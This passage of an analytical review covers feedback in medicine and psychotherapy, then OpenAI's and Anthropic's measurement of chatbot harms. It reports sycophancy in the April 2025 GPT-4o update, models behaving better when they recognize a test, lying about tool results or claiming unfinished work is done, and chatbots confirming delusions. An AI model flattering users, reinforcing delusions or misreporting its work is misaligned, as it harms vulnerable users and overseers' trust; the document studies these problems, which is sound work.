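| 3 | 17 | Above the warning limit, but not yet a signal |
| 4 | 18 | Signal, because two of the last three quarters were above the warning limit |

A signal is a reason to look for a cause, which may be outside the team's control. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* stresses that patients differ from one another far more than factory products do, so hospitals need to adjust their charts for the mix of patients. Otherwise, unusually sick patients in one quarter can make the surgery look bad.

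Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments to receive such charts every quarter for two years or to carry on as usual. They took outcomes for all 155,362 patients in the analysis from the national hospital billing database. In each department that received charts, a surgeon and a colleague attended three days of training, displayed the charts in the operating room, led team meetings and kept a log of changes in care. On average, each pair reported 20 changes and seven meetings, which lasted nearly an hour and had about nine people present.

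The main outcome was the share of patients who died in the hospital, had a long stay in intensive care, needed another operation or had a severe complication within 30 days. It rose from 10.9% to 11.1% in the hospitals with charts and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the others. A typical hospital with charts would therefore have seen no improvement if it had looked only at its own figures. After adjustment for differences between patients, the program lowered the risk by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, or one event avoided for every 114 patients. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.4% with charts and rose from 1.6% to 1.7% without. The program prevented an estimated 93 deaths, but the interval runs from 2 to 183.

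This is much stronger evidence than the overdose letters provide, because the researchers measured harm to patients directly. The charts' own contribution is less clear. The median hospital had only three signals in two years, some of which indicated improvement, yet the teams logged an average of 20 changes. Many of those probably weren't responses to a signal. The regular meetings may have mattered more than the statistics. Duclos and colleagues write that "measurement alone does not, however, result in improvement", and they acknowledge that attention to quality, rather than the charts, could explain the result.

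The nine hospitals that followed the program most closely had the largest reductions. But they were not randomly assigned to follow it closely, and they may simply have been better at improving care. All 40 departments were also volunteers, the first to respond of the 134 eligible.

In a less encouraging trial in the United States, adding weekly control charts to the usual monitoring of infections after surgery did not reduce infections. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* covers 237,704 operations at 29 community hospitals. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual monitoring, and investigators identified 458 infections in which staff had missed at least two recommended precautions, compared with 120. There were 0.87 infections per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that could be due to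 chance.

The American hospitals already had expert support for investigating infections, which may have left less room for improvement. The French program also put trained staff in each surgical team in charge of making changes, which may explain the different results, though no trial has compared the two programs. Hospitals are adopting control charts anyway. Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, tested training in how to use the charts at English hospitals and found that use rose both with and without the training. They call for research that links the charts to patient safety.

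### Therapists and the clients who get worse

Psychotherapists can underestimate how many of their clients will get worse, even though they meet them regularly. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict how their clients would do. The therapists expected 3 of 550 clients to deteriorate, and 40 did, according to *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*.

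Hannan and colleagues also tested rules that compared clients' questionnaire answers with their expected progress. By the third session, the rules had identified 85% of the clients who got worse, and by the end of treatment they had identified all of them. A rule that flagged every client would also catch everyone who got worse, so a clinic would need to know the number of false alarms too.

Therapists can miss deterioration even when the data are in their own files. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) studied a university counseling center where clients filled in a symptom questionnaire before each session. The researchers read therapists' notes from 70 sessions chosen because the client's score was substantially worse than at the start of therapy. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned any deterioration. In another 41 cases, the score had worsened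 since the previous session by more than twice the amount that counts as a reliable change, and 13 notes (32%) mentioned it. The center had no system for alerting therapists to the scores, though some therapists may have noticed the change without writing it down.

Routine outcome monitoring, also called progress feedback, is an attempt to provide such a system. Clients answer a questionnaire throughout treatment, and therapists see the scores, often next to an expected recovery curve. Unlike an overdose letter, this feedback reaches therapists while they can still help the client.

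de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients, some of them without random assignment. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.20). If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average patient in the feedback group did better than about 56% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The benefit was similar for patients who were not progressing as expected, at 0.17. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout, with an odds ratio of 1.19. If 25% of patients would otherwise drop out, that corresponds to about 22% with feedback.

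These effects are smaller than early results suggested. According to an analysis of nine randomized trials described in *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry*, feedback could halve the number of patients who deteriorate. Reviewers have since included more research groups and more kinds of patients. De Jong and colleagues surveyed ten meta-analyses in 2024 for *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* and found small to medium effects overall. They also found that clinics still underuse the method.

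The average effect is small partly because some therapists ignore the feedback. The 2021 meta-analysis cites one study in which only half of the therapists actively used the reports, and feedback helped only the patients of those who did. In another trial, the program never properly started at one of the two sites, and feedback had no effect there. *Routine Outcome Monitoring (ROM) and Feedback* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into collecting data, feeding them back and adapting the therapy. A clinic that does the first two well but not the third may not improve its patients' outcomes.

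### Would the same feedback work at an AI company?

All of this feedback depended on records that connect care with its results. California pharmacies must report every prescription for a controlled drug to a state database, and the Los Angeles researchers used it to find at least one prescriber for 236 of 316 people who had died of an opioid overdose. The French researchers had the national billing database, and therapists could ask their clients. Medical examiners have no similar database that shows which chatbot a dead person had talked to or what it wrote. Even where records exist, the law may prevent their use. Kim Collins, then president of the National Association of Medical Examiners, told Scientific American that pathologists in some places can't disclose an individual's cause of death.

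If an AI company learned of a user's death, it is not obvious who should be told. Jason Doctor told KFF Health News that the opioid crisis "always feels like it is happening elsewhere" to clinicians who know of no deaths in their own practice. The letters countered that feeling by naming a patient the recipient had treated. By contrast, a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user results from the work of many people, such as those who chose the training data and those who wrote the self-harm policy, none of whom ever met the user. The Cochrane review also found that people respond less to their team's data than to their own, which is another reason to doubt that a company would react as an individual doctor does.

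The best counterexample is the French trial, in which the charts showed the results of whole departments rather than individual surgeons, and fewer patients died. But the typical department had only six participating surgeons, who had operated on the patients in the charts and could change their practice the next day. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a small team that is responsible for one safeguard and has the authority to change it.

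An AI company can change every conversation at once, whereas a psychotherapy clinic has to persuade its therapists one at a time and may lose half of them. This also makes the company's mistakes more harmful, because if it overreacts, it does so with all of its users. In San Diego, hundreds of clinicians reacted to the letter separately. Some may have overreacted and others may have ignored it, but on average they made a modest change.

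Vivid news makes overreaction more likely. The San Diego researchers think their letter worked partly because people rely on recent and memorable events. After a widely reported death, a company might program its chatbot to answer every mention of sadness with a helpline number, without knowing whether this helps anyone. A control chart could help prevent such overreaction by showing whether the event is part of a wider change.

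However, the charts' control limits would be much narrower at a company's scale. If 1% of a million conversations in a month show signs of a crisis, the standard deviation is 0.01 percentage points, and the control limits are 0.97% and 1.03%. An influx of teenage users or a small change to the classifier could push the rate outside those limits. The company could rule out chance almost every month without knowing whether its product had become more dangerous.

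Commercial motives are harder to compare. A safer chatbot may be less engaging, and a company may prefer not to collect evidence that could be used against it in court. Doctors have legal worries too, and KFF Health News notes that some have been charged over patients' overdose deaths. The San Diego researchers were careful not to blame the recipients in their letter.

The San Diego medical examiner's office sent its letters without being asked, and the researchers used the state database to check whether prescribing changed, so the trial also did not rely on the recipients' goodwill. The French program, however, depended on departments that had volunteered. The San Diego arrangement is probably the better model for a company that has reasons to ignore evidence of harm, but outsiders would need access to conversation data to see whether the company had changed anything.

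## OpenAI's measurements of conversations about suicide, psychosis and dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI used its conversation records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is abnormally high energy and poor judgment. OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where it also claimed that a new version of its model gave far fewer bad responses to these users.

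### How the company arrives at a rate

OpenAI first writes a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing signs of trouble in a conversation and the responses it does and doesn't want from ChatGPT. Outside clinicians review the definitions. OpenAI then gives real conversations to a grader, a language model with written instructions for deciding whether a text fits a category in the guide. Clinicians also rate a smaller set of responses.

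The announcement gives few details about sampling, but OpenAI researchers later described a similar procedure more fully in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They drew conversations at random and removed information that could identify the user. They excluded people who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a more private mode. Someone who wants to talk about suicide may well choose that mode, so the sample could miss some of the most relevant conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, checked the last response in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehavior.

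This kind of work produces two different rates:

prevalence = users who show signs of distress in a week ÷ all users active that week

failure rate = responses that break the policy ÷ all responses graded

Prevalence describes the users, while the failure rate depends on both the users and the chatbot's behavior. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 responses go to suicidal users and that 10% of those responses are bad. The failure rate is then 5 per 100,000. It would fall to 2.5 if the chatbot made half as many mistakes or if half of the suicidal users stopped using it.

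### The October 2025 estimates

The table shows the share of weekly users with each kind of sign and three measures of how much undesired responses fell. The reductions in the test column are calculated from the scores in the announcement. On the psychosis and mania test, for example, the share of responses that complied with the policy rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of undesired responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

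| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in real use | Fall on hard tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares in the table had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

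The three measures of improvement differ partly because they use different baselines. For real use and the tests, OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 it launched on October 3 with the August 15 version. The clinicians, who rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

The test results probably make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical supplement, says that the company built the tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, which partly explains the August model's low scores. The company also uses its taxonomies both to teach the model and to grade it. A high score is good evidence that the model learned the policy, but it can't show that the policy helps people.

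The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, but the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. For roughly a quarter of the responses, then, there was no agreed answer for the grader to match.

The figures for real use seem the most important, but the announcement doesn't give the rates before the change. A 65% fall could mean, for example, that ChatGPT used to respond badly to 20 of every 100 messages from people in crisis and now does so to 7, or that the rate fell from 20 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. The first improvement would affect a hundred times as many messages as the second.

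### Why most flags for a rare event are wrong

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates because the conversations are so rare. It compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An example with invented accuracy figures shows how large the effect is. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of the users who really do show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). If 0.15% of users show signs, 100,000 users would divide up like this:

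| | Show signs | Show no signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are right, or about 12%, so if the company alerted a relative every time, about seven in eight alerts would be wrong. If a reviewer with the same accuracy then checked each flagged user and made mistakes unrelated to the classifier's, about 122 correct flags and 10 false ones would remain, and 92% of the flags would be right. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a novelist's draft of a suicide note could fool both the classifier and the reviewer. The two checks together would also miss 28 of the 150 people.

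False flags distort the estimate of prevalence too. The classifier in the example flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. A company that knows how often its classifier errs can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, that is (1.134% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.15%. But the correction is accurate only if the company knows the false-flag rate very precisely. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1.1% of the other users instead of 1%, it would flag 1.233% of all users, and the same formula would give 0.26%. That error of a tenth of a percentage point would raise the estimate from 1.35 million people a week to more than 2.3 million. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of the system behind its estimates, so the 0.15% is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

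Even a perfect classifier would find only users whose messages show signs of a problem. The 0.15% does not include a user who is planning suicide but only asks ChatGPT for help with a cover letter.

### The missing history

Within days of the estimates' publication, a former head of OpenAI's product safety team objected in a New York Times essay that the company had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. The essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, calls for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, and notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety matters.

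The complaint about missing comparisons applies more strongly to OpenAI's estimate of how many users are in distress than to its measurements of the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI compared its October model with the August one, though only in relative terms. It gave a single estimate of the share of users in distress, without the obvious comparison, which would be the same rate a few months earlier.

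OpenAI may not have had an earlier measurement ready. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when some users were having disturbing conversations with ChatGPT, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company could still have run its new classifier on any older conversations it had kept, just as it ran its new tests on the August model.

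OpenAI comes closest to answering this in the announcement itself, where it says that its tools will evolve and that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". Statistical agencies face the same difficulty whenever they redefine unemployment or poverty. They usually apply both the old and new definitions for a while, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the definition.

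No newer estimate of prevalence seems to have replaced the original. OpenAI's February 2026 update didn't include one, and in August 2026 Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still cited the 0.15% figure from the previous fall. But OpenAI has published failure rates for several successive models, as part of research on predicting how a model will behave.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

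OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and presented it in June 2026. Suppose the company is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It takes a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and cuts each one off after a user message. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply to that message. Graders label the replies, and the share that breaks a given policy is the forecast for that policy. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with GPT-5.4, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

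Models don't seem to recognize the replayed conversations as tests. This is an important advantage over written tests, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with a real user. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations.

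The company tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older prompts. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

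For the three categories closest to the October announcement, the results were uneven. The figures are policy-breaking responses per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

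Responses that encouraged unhealthy reliance became two and a half times as common, reaching three times the forecast rate. A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced a fall of about 80% in undesired responses in the same area. The two results are compatible because the October figure was for ChatGPT's default model, while the newer figures are for the slower Thinking models and use a different denominator. They suggest that an improvement in one model may not carry over to another.

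The apparent improvement on self-harm is much less certain. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. If it graded one response in each, the rates correspond to about 10 and 26 bad responses, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance could also easily explain the rise in responses that reinforced delusions, but the rise in bad responses involving emotional reliance, from about 25 to 225, is far too large to be chance. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so a company that compared only one week before a release with one week after it could draw the wrong conclusion.

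Deployment Simulation supplies a counterfactual because it shows what two models would write to the same person at the same point in a conversation. But the replay stops at the new model's reply. The user's actual next message answered the old model, so there is no way to know what the user would have written or done after reading the new model's reply.

The check after release also cannot reveal kinds of harm that the graders miss. The same graders score the forecast and the real conversations, so they would miss the harm in both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

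The method gives developers very good feedback because the results are specific to the model they are about to release and arrive while they can still change it. Clinicians in the trials of audit and feedback rarely got feedback that timely. OpenAI reports that it has already used the results to inform safeguards and release decisions, but it doesn't describe a release that it changed or delayed because of them.

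### Can outsiders run the same test?

Only OpenAI has recent ChatGPT conversations to replay, so its researchers tested whether public conversations could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed in return that researchers could publish the anonymized text. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the responses in 19 categories, and compared the results with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

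The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. This is surprisingly accurate for conversations that were two or three years old. With this accuracy, developers would be able to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but often not whether a new model is better than the last.

The estimates' errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most related to agentic work as in the other categories. In agentic work, a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. The six categories include lying about a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. WildChat contains little agentic use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

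For conversations about suicide, the size of the sample is a more basic obstacle. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, an auditor who replayed 100,000 conversations would expect to find about four responses that gave unsafe help with self-harm. The count could easily be two or seven by chance alone. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that people who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. An outside group would need a much larger sample, or one with more conversations about self-harm, to check OpenAI's figures on the subject.

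The researchers also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may favor OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would have been a better check for this bias.

### Remembering warning signs from earlier conversations

All of these rates are based on individual conversations, but a dangerous situation may develop over several. For example, a user might describe anger at a coworker in one chat and ask in another, a few days later, how to find out where someone lives, which would look alarming only if the two chats were read together.

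In May 2026, OpenAI described a safeguard for such cases. When a conversation suggests a serious risk, a separate model writes short factual notes called safety summaries. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations to decide whether to withhold details, calm the situation or suggest something safer. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

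In OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. In separate tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI again left out the starting rates, but the reported improvement limits how high they could have been. The share of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so if it grew by 52% in relative terms, it started at no more than about 66%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it started at no more than 48%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing in at least a third of the test cases about harm to others. OpenAI wrote these conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so the failure rate among real users could be much lower. Readers also can't work out from the published figures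 how many real conversations the safeguard changes.

OpenAI also had the notes themselves graded, in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because ChatGPT may carry a mistake in a note into later conversations and treat a harmless user as a threat. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, but that test would provide little information about the few people affected by a wrong note.

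### Looking for harm in users' reactions

A grader with a fixed list of categories can only find the problems on the list. In early 2026, OpenAI described a method that starts from the user's reaction instead. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), AI judges read past conversations and picked out those in which the user's mood got worse. For each one, the judge considered whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and gave evidence from the text. The judges then grouped similar problems.

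Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT kept suggesting ways to do it while the user grew increasingly anxious about getting a response from her. In another, ChatGPT wrote Excel code that deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet, and the user then reported that all the data was gone.

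The spreadsheet case is unusual in this material because it includes a downstream outcome. OpenAI learned of that outcome only because the user came back to complain, which someone hospitalized after a suicide attempt probably won't do.

A change of mood is also a poor proxy for harm in the conversations that the October announcement covered. A user may be furious when ChatGPT rightly refuses to help with a dangerous plan, and delighted when it agrees with a delusion. Users' ratings of responses have the same weakness. The doubled rate of violations is also only an association. People going through a divorce or an illness may become sadder as they talk, and may also raise subjects on which a chatbot is more likely to go wrong. Sheahan treats worsening mood as a reason to look more closely at a conversation, not as something to train the model to avoid, which seems right.

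The judges seem to improve as their underlying models improve. On a test set that human experts had labeled, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o1, and its severity estimates were closer to the experts'.

OpenAI has also begun to publish data on what users do after a safety behavior. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, summarized in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or ended the chat within five minutes. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working.

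This is more informative than counting reminders, but it lacks a comparison. ChatGPT shows the reminders during long sessions, and many of those would have ended soon anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by showing the reminder to a random half of the teenagers who would normally see it. Withholding break reminders for a few weeks would be much easier to justify than withholding a crisis number. To learn whether shorter chats are better for teenagers, OpenAI would also have to track how the teenagers are doing over time, as it did with adults in a trial with MIT.

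## Conversations that users approve of but that may harm them

AI companies can also learn about a chatbot's answers from whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and whether they come back the next day. This feedback is plentiful and easy to collect, but users give it before they find out what a conversation will lead to. In spring 2025, OpenAI relied on such feedback when it released a model that it had to withdraw within days.

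### The evidence for the April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In an example from a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted, a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

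OpenAI's training method is part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

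Suppose a user asks a model about a weak business plan. The model could point out the flaws or praise the plan.

| Response | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

When the ratings count for more than half of the total, training favors praise. OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights, and its diagnosis is tentative. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

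Most of the evidence before the launch was favorable, including generally good results from offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of prompts. Safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. But none of the tests in the launch process tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

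OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups. The company compared the groups' ratings, their preferences between responses and how they used ChatGPT. Employees told the Times that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return daily. If OpenAI assigned the groups by chance, as is usual, this was a randomized trial that gave good evidence that the update made people like ChatGPT more. But the test did not measure whether people were better off.

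An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose that 100,000 users try a new model and 80% of them approve of it. If 0.07% of the users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the share that OpenAI estimated later that year, that is about 70 people. Even if all 70 switched from approving to disapproving, the approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, about half the standard error of the measurement.

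The one unfavorable signal came from expert testers, who try out each model by hand in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Accounts differ on how clearly they warned the company. OpenAI writes that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that some felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the launch. The company trusted the users' approval over the testers' judgment, which it later called "the wrong call".

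### A quick rollback and a slow response

OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the fault was easy to see. Users complained at once about the absurd flattery. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided to withdraw the new version. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

The restored version, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before. OpenAI told users that they now had a model with "more balanced behavior", which was true in comparison with the version it had just withdrawn.

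The company had received signs of more serious trouble weeks before the update. Khaleej Times reports that in March 2025, Altman and other executives received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and believed that it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it could not tell whether a few unusual people or thousands were having such experiences.

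The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. These cases don't show how common such crises were or how many ChatGPT caused, but they do show what happened to some users, which the A/B test did not measure. Emails from users are also poor evidence of how often a problem occurs, but they can be a good reason to start measuring it.

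Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By August, it reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

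OpenAI's commitment to let qualitative doubts block a launch addresses the mistake it made in April. But most of the changes help the company judge how its model behaves, and only the plan to measure long-term usefulness might show how users are doing.

### Analyzing conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic has studied a wider set of conversations that users might approve of and later regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used a tool that lets AI models read the conversations and shows researchers only general patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

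1. A model describes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private information.
2. The tool converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers.
3. It discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private information.
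5. Another check by a model removes any summary that still contains private details.

In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the summaries, but they acknowledge that Clio does not formally guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed that an attacker could extract private information from a local copy of the system.

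A tool like this could also let outsiders study a company's data without seeing the conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external institutions design and run their own studies with Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Stanford and Oxford each analyzed about 250,000 Claude conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, analyzed a similar number from Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic paid for the analyses and reviewed all the output before sharing it, so the researchers were not fully independent.

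### What "disempowerment potential" means

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could push someone toward any of these. The researchers compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest.

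Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to filter out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated each conversation's potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values, which the researchers call "actualized" disempowerment. The table shows how often the model found severe potential and how often it found these signs.

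| Type of distortion | What the model looked for | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude supports false or unfounded beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user leaves personal decisions or messages to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the sample of 1.5 million, these rates correspond to about 1,150 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion, 710 for value judgment distortion and 250 for action distortion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development,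 which made up about 40% of use.

Severe reality distortion usually began when users presented theories, such as that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built further claims on that answer. In the action category, Claude most often wrote complete messages for users to send to a partner or relative.

These rates look more precise than they are, because the model's ratings are imperfect. To check the ratings, a human labeler rated 50 conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons. Across 350 ratings, the model chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement on a subjective question, but when events are this rare, even a small share of false positives could greatly inflate the count, as with OpenAI's estimates of users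 in distress. Anthropic found moderate reality distortion potential in about 1 in 245 conversations, so if the model mistook even a tenth of such conversations for severe ones, the mistakes would account for about half of the severe cases.

A more basic limitation, which Anthropic stresses, is that the study measured potential harm, not confirmed harm. The researchers saw single conversations, without knowing what the person believed beforehand or did afterwards. For example, in one artificial conversation they used to test Claude, a tired user with a report due had not eaten by 1 p.m. and asked the chatbot to decide what to do. The researchers compared two responses, which both advised eating first and then returning to the report. They classed the one that gave orders as supporting disempowerment and the one that asked what sounded doable as avoiding it, though it is hard to see how the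 orders would have hurt this user.

### How users rated the conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three types.

This result shows that users who were at risk by the researchers' definition generally did not use the buttons to warn the company. It doesn't prove that users liked the distortion itself, because they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer to the same message. Someone who asks for a message to send to an ex-partner may give a thumbs-up just because Claude wrote one. People who click the buttons may also differ from other users.

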